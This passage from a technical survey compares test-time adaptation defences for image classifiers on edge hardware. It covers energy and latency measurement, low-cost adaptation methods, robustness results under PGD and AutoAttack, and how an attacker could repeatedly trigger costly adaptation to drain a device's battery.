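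2. **Warm up.** Run a few dozen batches through both the static model and the defence, and discard the timings. The first batches include one-off work such as loading libraries and reserving memory. On a GPU, let pending work finish before each timer reading.

3. **Measure idle power.** Load the model, connect the camera, and record the power for several minutes without processing any images. Report energy both with and without this baseline. A Raspberry Pi 4 in the cucumber study drew 2.52 watts when idle and 5.41 watts when running its slowest configuration, which took 106 J per fruit in total but 56 J above idle. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't say whether they subtracted idle power. Their figures for the same type of board imply only about 2.4 watts during adaptation, so they may have done so. The total matters most if the device could otherwise switch off, and the net figure if it stays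 on anyway.

4. **Match the power readings to the work.** An external meter has its own clock, which can drift from the device's. *PlatformX* (2025), a system for measuring neural networks on phones, triggers the meter at the start and end of each inference and keeps only the samples in between. Built-in sensors are simpler. *CoDAT* (2026) reads them on a Jetson AGX Orin, and on a Raspberry Pi 5 it multiplies voltage by current for each supply line and adds up the results. Use a run long enough to contain many power samples, then divide by the number of images and repetitions. The cucumber study's test program repeats each measurement five times by default, which would have multiplied the energy per fruit by five if nobody had changed the setting.

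5. **Let the device heat up.** Run the defence continuously for at least 30 minutes in the enclosure it will have in use, and log temperature, clock speed and latency. The Raspberry Pi in the cucumber study settled within about 90 seconds and peaked at 53 °C, well below the 80 °C at which it would have slowed down. That was for ordinary inference in a room at 21 °C. A defence that never lets the processor rest, inside a sealed camera in the sun, may behave quite differently.

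6. **Include the waiting time.** Feed in images at the rate of the real camera and time each one from capture to prediction, so that the result includes the time spent filling a batch. At $r$ images per second, the defence keeps up only if it finishes a batch of $b$ images within $b/r$ seconds, and otherwise a queue builds up. In Fang and colleagues' test with a fast stream, EATA's total time per batch, including waiting, was 2.11 times its processing time.

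7. **Report the slowest inputs.** An average can hide delays that matter in use. *LAD-BNet* (2025), an energy-forecasting model, took 150 ms on average on a Raspberry Pi 4, but the slowest 1% of predictions took at least 210 ms. Give the median, the 95th and 99th percentiles, and the maximum. Repeat the test with the other programs the device normally runs, since three competing processes made adaptation take about four times as long in Fang and colleagues' tests.

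8. **Time attacked images separately.** Some defences do more work on inputs that look suspicious. REAL, for example, skips images that look clean, so its average time on clean images would be too low for a device under attack. An attacker might even send images designed to trigger the longest computation, in order to drain the battery or delay other inputs.

9. **Find the memory limit.** Record peak memory for the whole process, and increase the batch size until the defence fails. Leave room for the camera software and anything else that shares the memory.

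10. **Measure accuracy at the same speed.** Use the batch size, number format and number of updates from the timing runs, and count a missed or late prediction as an error. For robust accuracy, run the attacks in advance on a larger computer and replay the attacked images on the device. Compare the result with the static model on the same stream.

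## Reducing the cost of adaptation

The backward pass takes much of the time and nearly all of the extra memory in a test-time update. Researchers have tried to shrink it, replace it with extra forward passes, or adapt to fewer inputs. Most of this work aims at natural shifts. The measurements below for EcoTTA, MECTA, AdaShadow, LeanTTA, FOA, EVA-0 and ELaTTA all come from changes of scene or simulated corruption. None involves an attacker, so any comment on how these methods would behave under attack is an inference from how they work. Robust Feature Inference is the exception, as it was designed and tested as a defence.

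### Storing fewer features

Tent stores features throughout the network. *EcoTTA* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by freezing the whole original network, dividing it into four or five parts, and attaching a small trainable network to each part. Only these small networks need stored features. They also need a short period of training on the original data before deployment, so the method doesn't suit someone who has only the finished model.

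With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C, the four-part version of EcoTTA used 296 MB for parameters and activations, compared with 925 MB for Tent and 91 MB for the static model. Its average error was 14.4%, compared with Tent's 15.2%. Using five parts lowered the error to 14.1% but raised the memory to 498 MB. EcoTTA was still slower than Tent when Fang and colleagues timed both, probably because it still has to backpropagate through most of the frozen network.

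EcoTTA minimises entropy only on images whose entropy is already low, and adds a penalty when the output of the parts it adds to the frozen network moves far from that network's own features. The penalty would limit the damage from a bad update, but also how much a defence could correct. EcoTTA's entropy filter has the same weakness against PGD as EATA's.

MECTA, also from 2023, prunes the update and stores only some of the features. Dong and colleagues ran it with a ResNet-18 on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, where it used 59.8 MB with batches of 16, while Tent used 101.1 MB with batches of 64. Part of that difference comes from the batch size, since with single images MECTA used 46.4 MB and Tent used 48.0 MB. MECTA was also only slightly faster than Tent on a Jetson NX, where Fang and colleagues measured 32.1 ms per image for MECTA and 33.2 ms for Tent.

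### Choosing layers within a time limit

AdaShadow, Fang and colleagues' own system, updates only the layers that seem to need it. During the forward pass, it records the mean and variance of each layer's features and compares them with a running average from earlier batches. Layers whose features have changed more get higher importance scores. Scoring a ResNet-50 this way took 0.11 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, compared with 2.98 seconds for a method that uses gradients.

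AdaShadow then predicts how long each layer's update will take at the processor's current temperature and workload, and picks the set of layers with the highest total score that fits the time limit. The layers' separate times can't be added together, because updating an early layer requires passing the gradient back through all the later ones. Suppose passing the gradient back through a layer and updating its weights take 2 ms each. Updating only the third-last layer takes 6 ms, as does updating both of the last two. If the third-last layer scores 4 and the last two score 1 and 2, AdaShadow would update only the third-last layer under a 6 ms limit. To make the new prediction, it reuses the features computed before the first updated layer.

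On photographs from changing scenes, AdaShadow took 13.1 ms per image, about 2.5 times faster than Tent, and used 56% less energy. Its accuracy was 89.9%, compared with Tent's 87.8%. AdaShadow appears to add only 2.9 ms to the static model's 10.2 ms, but that baseline is doubtful. In the CIFAR-10-C tests, Fang and colleagues list 9.8 ms for the static model but only 5.2 to 6.1 ms for three methods that also need a full forward pass, so the static timings may come from a different set-up.

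A defence based on AdaShadow would have to reset the running averages as well as the weights. These averages determine which layers change and serve as the target for the update, so attacked images could distort both the choice of layers and the target for later users.

### Adapting without a backward pass

#### Correcting the statistics

Dong and colleagues' LeanTTA changes only the normalisation statistics and handles one image at a time. At each layer, it blends the image's mean and variance with the stored values. If the blended mean is far from the stored one, it moves the blend part of the way back. For example, with a stored mean of 5, an image mean of 9 and a weight of one quarter for the image, the blend is 6, and a large distance might bring it back to 5.5. The method returns to the stored values after each image, so one user's image can't affect another's.

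LeanTTA needs no gradients, so it works on quantised networks, which store numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 and usually can't run a backward pass. On the Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a quantised ResNet-18 took 11.2 MB with or without LeanTTA. Adaptation increased the time per image from 0.16 to 0.19 seconds and raised accuracy on abruptly changing corruptions from 75.9% to 78.8%.

LeanTTA compares less favourably with a fully optimised static model. Merging all the normalisation layers into the convolutions cut the running time to 0.065 seconds, but LeanTTA can't adapt merged layers. Adapting the first half of the network and merging the rest took 0.118 seconds, 1.8 times as long as the fully merged network, and kept nearly all of the accuracy gain.

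Updating the normalisation statistics alone is unlikely to stop an attack. Doing so lowered the robust accuracy of Dent's adversarially trained network by two points. LeanTTA changes the statistics less, so it might do less harm.

#### Trying random changes

*Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (Niu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) introduces FOA, which leaves the network's weights unchanged and searches for a prompt. The prompt is a few extra vectors placed before the image patches in a vision transformer. The search uses CMA-ES, which draws random candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them, and moves and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. FOA scores each prompt by the entropy of the predictions and by how closely the features' means and standard deviations match those of clean images. For ImageNet, 32 unlabelled clean images are enough to estimate those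 statistics.

With a ViT-Base, a mid-sized vision transformer, FOA used 832 MB of memory and Tent used 5,165 MB, about six times as much. The paper's headline figure is a 24-fold reduction, but it relies on an estimate that an 8-bit network would need a quarter of FOA's memory. FOA is also very slow because it runs the network 28 times for each batch.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-0*, needed only two forward passes. For each image, their method draws a random direction $z$ in the space of normalisation parameters and runs the network with a small step $\mu z$ added to the parameters, then with the same step subtracted. The difference in loss gives an estimate of the gradient:

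$$\hat g = \frac{\ell(\theta+\mu z)-\ell(\theta-\mu z)}{2\mu}\,z .$$

If $\mu$ is 0.02 and the loss is 0.50 after the step along $+z$ and 0.54 after the step along $-z$, the gradient estimate is $-z$, so gradient descent moves the parameters towards $+z$, where the loss was lower. A single direction gives only a rough estimate of the full gradient. Using a separate direction for each image, instead of one for the whole batch, raised the estimate's similarity to the true gradient from 0.015 to 0.190, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

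Random updates also tend to lower entropy by scaling up all the scores, which makes predictions more confident without improving them. EVA-0 therefore rescales both sets of scores to the same length before computing the entropy, and pulls the parameters slightly towards their original values after each update.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on a Jetson Orin Nano, using a ViT-Base and severely corrupted ImageNet photographs:

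| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Accuracy (%) | Images per second | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 0 | 55.5 | 28.96 | 917 |
| Tent | 1 | 1 | 59.6 | 14.03 | 3,425 |
| SAR | 1 or 2 | 0 to 2 | 62.7 | 7.02 | 3,425 |
| DeYO | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | 65.7 | 10.05 | 3,186 |
| FOA | 28 | 0 | 66.3 | 1.00 | 924 |
| EVA-0 | 2 | 0 | 66.7 | 14.08 | 919 |

EVA-0 thus uses almost three-quarters less memory than Tent but is no faster. FOA depends heavily on the statistics from clean images. With entropy alone, its accuracy was 55.9%, barely above the static model's, and fell to 22.3% when the corruptions followed one another without a reset. EVA-0, also with entropy alone, was 64.6% accurate in both settings.

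These results don't carry over directly to a defence that resets after every batch. EVA-0 predicts by averaging its two perturbed outputs. The effects of adding and subtracting the same small step nearly cancel, so the prediction is almost the same as before the update. If the defence then reset, the update would never affect a prediction, as happens with Tent's official code when resets are on. A third forward pass, after the update, would solve this, but one step based on random directions would probably correct few attacked images.

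An attacker can compute gradients on a larger computer, so removing the backward pass from the device doesn't hinder attacks. However, quantisation can hide gradients from an attack, so an evaluator should also test the quantised model on adversarial examples crafted against the full-precision model.

### Searching after the encoder

FOA and EVA-0 run the whole network for every candidate. ELaTTA, the method that Luo and colleagues tested on a Raspberry Pi 5, runs the image encoder once and then searches for a correction to its output:

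$$z' = z + Vp .$$

Here $z$ is the image feature, a list of 768 numbers. The columns of $V$ are the 16 directions in which features vary most on training images, and $p$ holds the 16 numbers to find. CMA-ES tries 96 candidates in eight rounds, and ELaTTA keeps the one with the lowest entropy. Testing a candidate requires running only the final classification layer. On the Raspberry Pi, the search took 87 ms, while one encoder pass took 652 ms. Running the encoder for all 96 candidates would have taken more than a minute.

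Two of Luo and colleagues' mathematical results suggest that this search would be a weak defence. The first splits the difference between the clean and the shifted feature into a part $\xi_\parallel$ that lies within the 16 directions and a part $\xi_\perp$ that lies outside them. After the correction, the squared distance to the clean feature is

$$\|\xi_\parallel + Vp\|^2 + \|\xi_\perp\|^2 ,$$

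so the search can't reduce the second part. An attacker can look for perturbations that mainly change the other 752 dimensions.

The second result gives a minimum distance the feature must move before the prediction can change. If the top class leads by $\gamma$ and no score changes by more than $K$ per unit of movement, this distance is at least $\gamma/(2K)$. For example, if a wrong class leads by 6 and $K = 1$, the correction has to move the feature by at least 3 units.

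Choosing the candidate with the lowest entropy also favours the existing answer. Suppose there are two classes, the wrong one leads by 1, and two candidates change that lead by +3 and −3. The wrong class would lead by 4 with the first candidate, and the right class would lead by 2 with the second. ELaTTA would choose the first because its prediction is more confident.

### Changing the last layer once

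ELaTTA leaves everything outside its chosen directions in place. Robust Feature Inference (RFI) removes it. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, which first appeared as *Fast Adaptive Test-Time Defense with Robust Features*, start from the features just before the last layer. They compute the covariance of these features over the training images and find its eigenvectors $u_i$, the independent directions of variation, with variances $\lambda_i$. If $\beta_c$ holds the last layer's weights for class $c$, each direction gets the score

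$$s_c(u_i) = \lambda_i\,(\beta_c^\top u_i)^2 .$$

RFI keeps the highest-scoring directions for each class, usually as many as there are classes, and combines them in a matrix $\tilde U$. It then replaces the last layer's weights $\beta$ with $\tilde U\tilde U^\top\beta$. The new layer is the same size, so predictions take no longer.

Suppose one direction has a variance of 9 and a weight of 1, and another has a variance of 0.01 and a weight of 3. Their scores are 9 and 0.09. On ordinary images, the first typically changes the class score by 3 and the second by only 0.3. But if an attacker can move the feature by 0.5 along either direction, the first changes the class score by 0.5 and the second by 1.5. Removing the second direction loses little information and prevents the attacker from using the more effective of the two.

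Singh and colleagues support RFI with a lower bound on the robustness of a set of features, but the bound doesn't show that removing directions helps, so the evidence for that has to come from the experiments. The bound's penalty for the attack is the same for every projection, and its other term grows with each direction kept, so for the version used in the experiments, the bound is highest when RFI removes nothing.

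#### Results under attack

The main test used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 40-step PGD at 8/255 run directly on each network. The last four rows are variants of adversarial training. The final column shows the original network's accuracy on images computed to fool the RFI version:

| Training | Clean, original → RFI (%) | PGD, original → RFI (%) | Original under attacks made on RFI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
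| Ordinary | 95.28 → 88.53 | 1.02 → 4.35 | 0.00 |
| PGD | 83.53 → 83.22 | 42.20 → 43.29 | 34.80 |
| Interpolated | 91.86 → 91.26 | 44.76 → 46.95 | 35.78 |
| Carlini–Wagner loss | 85.16 → 84.91 | 40.12 → 42.33 | 3.92 |
| TRADES | 81.22 → 80.68 | 51.93 → 53.50 | 51.70 |

RFI appears to add one or two points of robustness to the adversarially trained networks and lower their clean accuracy by less than one point. Singh and colleagues found similar gains with an l2 budget and with expectation over transformation.

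The last column casts doubt on these gains. As with Dent+, a transferred attack that does more damage than the direct one suggests that the direct attack was too weak. The direct attack may have missed adversarial examples for the RFI versions too, so a difference of one or two points is weak evidence of a gain. Singh and colleagues instead take the column as evidence that attacks on RFI are stronger.

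The results with temperature scaling raise the same concern. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, which changes the model's confidence but not its predictions, so it can't change the true robust accuracy. Yet the PGD-trained network with RFI reached a robust accuracy of 50.08% with temperature scaling and 43.29% without it, probably because the attack worked less well on the rescaled scores.

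Singh and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on models from RobustBench. For the Carmon model, they report that RFI raised accuracy from 59.53% to 60.72%. However, FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, reduced the RFI version's accuracy to 60.21% on its own, so the combined figure can't be higher than that and the gain is at most 0.7 points. For a stronger model from 2023, the usual setting lowered accuracy from 67.31% to 67.29%.

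#### Whether RFI is adaptive

RFI is a static defence added after training, not an adaptive one in the sense used here. It changes the weights once, using training data, and then treats every input the same way. Evaluators can attack it with standard tools because there is no update at test time to differentiate through.

Singh and colleagues also tried an adaptive version that recomputes the directions from test images. Under attacks transferred from the original networks at 8/255, the static version was 0.5 to 1.5 points better for three of the four adversarially trained networks and 0.8 points worse for the fourth. RFI's gain may be small, but it compares well with the adaptive defences that Croce and colleagues tested, several of which took much longer to run and weakened a robust model.

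### Adapting only when an input looks suspicious

Another way to save is to run the static model on every input and adapt only when a test raises an alarm. Let $T_0$ be the static model's time, $T_1$ the total time for an input that triggers adaptation, $T_{\text{test}}$ the time for the test, and $q$ the share of inputs that trigger it. The average time is

$$\bar T = T_0 + T_{\text{test}} + q\,(T_1 - T_0).$$

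The table applies this to Fang and colleagues' timings for Tent (10.2 and 33.2 ms) and to the earlier estimate for ten Dent updates (10 and 259 ms). The calculation assumes that the test adds no time, as is the case when it uses the entropy of the static prediction.

| Inputs that trigger adaptation | Tent, average per image (ms) | Ten Dent updates, average per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.4 | 12.5 |
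| 5% | 11.4 | 22.5 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 34.9 |
| 50% | 21.7 | 134.5 |
| 100% | 33.2 | 259.0 |

Even with ten updates per adaptation, a system processing 30 camera pictures a second could keep up on average if no more than about 9% of them triggered adaptation. But each picture that did would still take 259 ms, during which seven or eight more would arrive.

ReACT-CLIP's test wrongly flags 4.6% of clean images, which at these speeds would raise the average time per image from 10 to 21.5 ms even without an attack. If the test also has to run the model on two noisy copies of each image, as Defend-CLIP's does, the average rises to about 41.5 ms, which is too slow for the camera.

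Processing images in batches reduces the saving further. If each image has a 1% chance of triggering adaptation, independently of the others, 72% of batches of 128 will contain at least one that does. To keep the saving, the defence would have to move those images into a separate batch. Selecting images doesn't guarantee a saving either. SAR and DeYO learn only from selected images, but both were slower than Tent on the Jetson Orin Nano.

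#### Avoiding the trigger

Fang and colleagues describe a common rule for natural shifts, which is to run the backward pass only when confidence is low. As with the CLIP defences that first test for an attack, an attacker who doesn't trigger the test only has to fool the static model. PGD's confident errors often avoid triggering it even when the attack isn't designed to do so, and the 2026 attack on CLIP defences showed that more elaborate tests can fail too.

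#### Setting it off repeatedly

An attacker can also do the opposite and try to make the defence run as often as possible. Security researchers have demonstrated such slowdown attacks on other models whose computation depends on the input. An early-exit network, for example, has extra classifiers partway through and stops as soon as one of them is confident. An attacker can perturb an image so that none of the early classifiers is confident, which forces the network to run to the end. The final prediction may still be correct, so someone who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

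The same approach should also work against conditional adaptation, though this is an inference that has not been tested. It might be easier than causing an error, because the attacker only has to raise the quantity that the test measures. If that quantity is entropy, the attacker could raise it by gradient ascent without knowing the true label.

In the camera example, the processor draws 10 watts while working and the battery holds 50 watt-hours. If 1% of pictures each trigger ten updates, the battery lasts about 13 hours. An attacker who triggers the defence on three pictures a second keeps the processor constantly busy, which drains the battery in five hours and makes the camera miss pictures.

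Limiting the number of adaptations per minute would protect the battery, but the attacker could use up the allowance with decoys and then send the real attack while only the static model is running.
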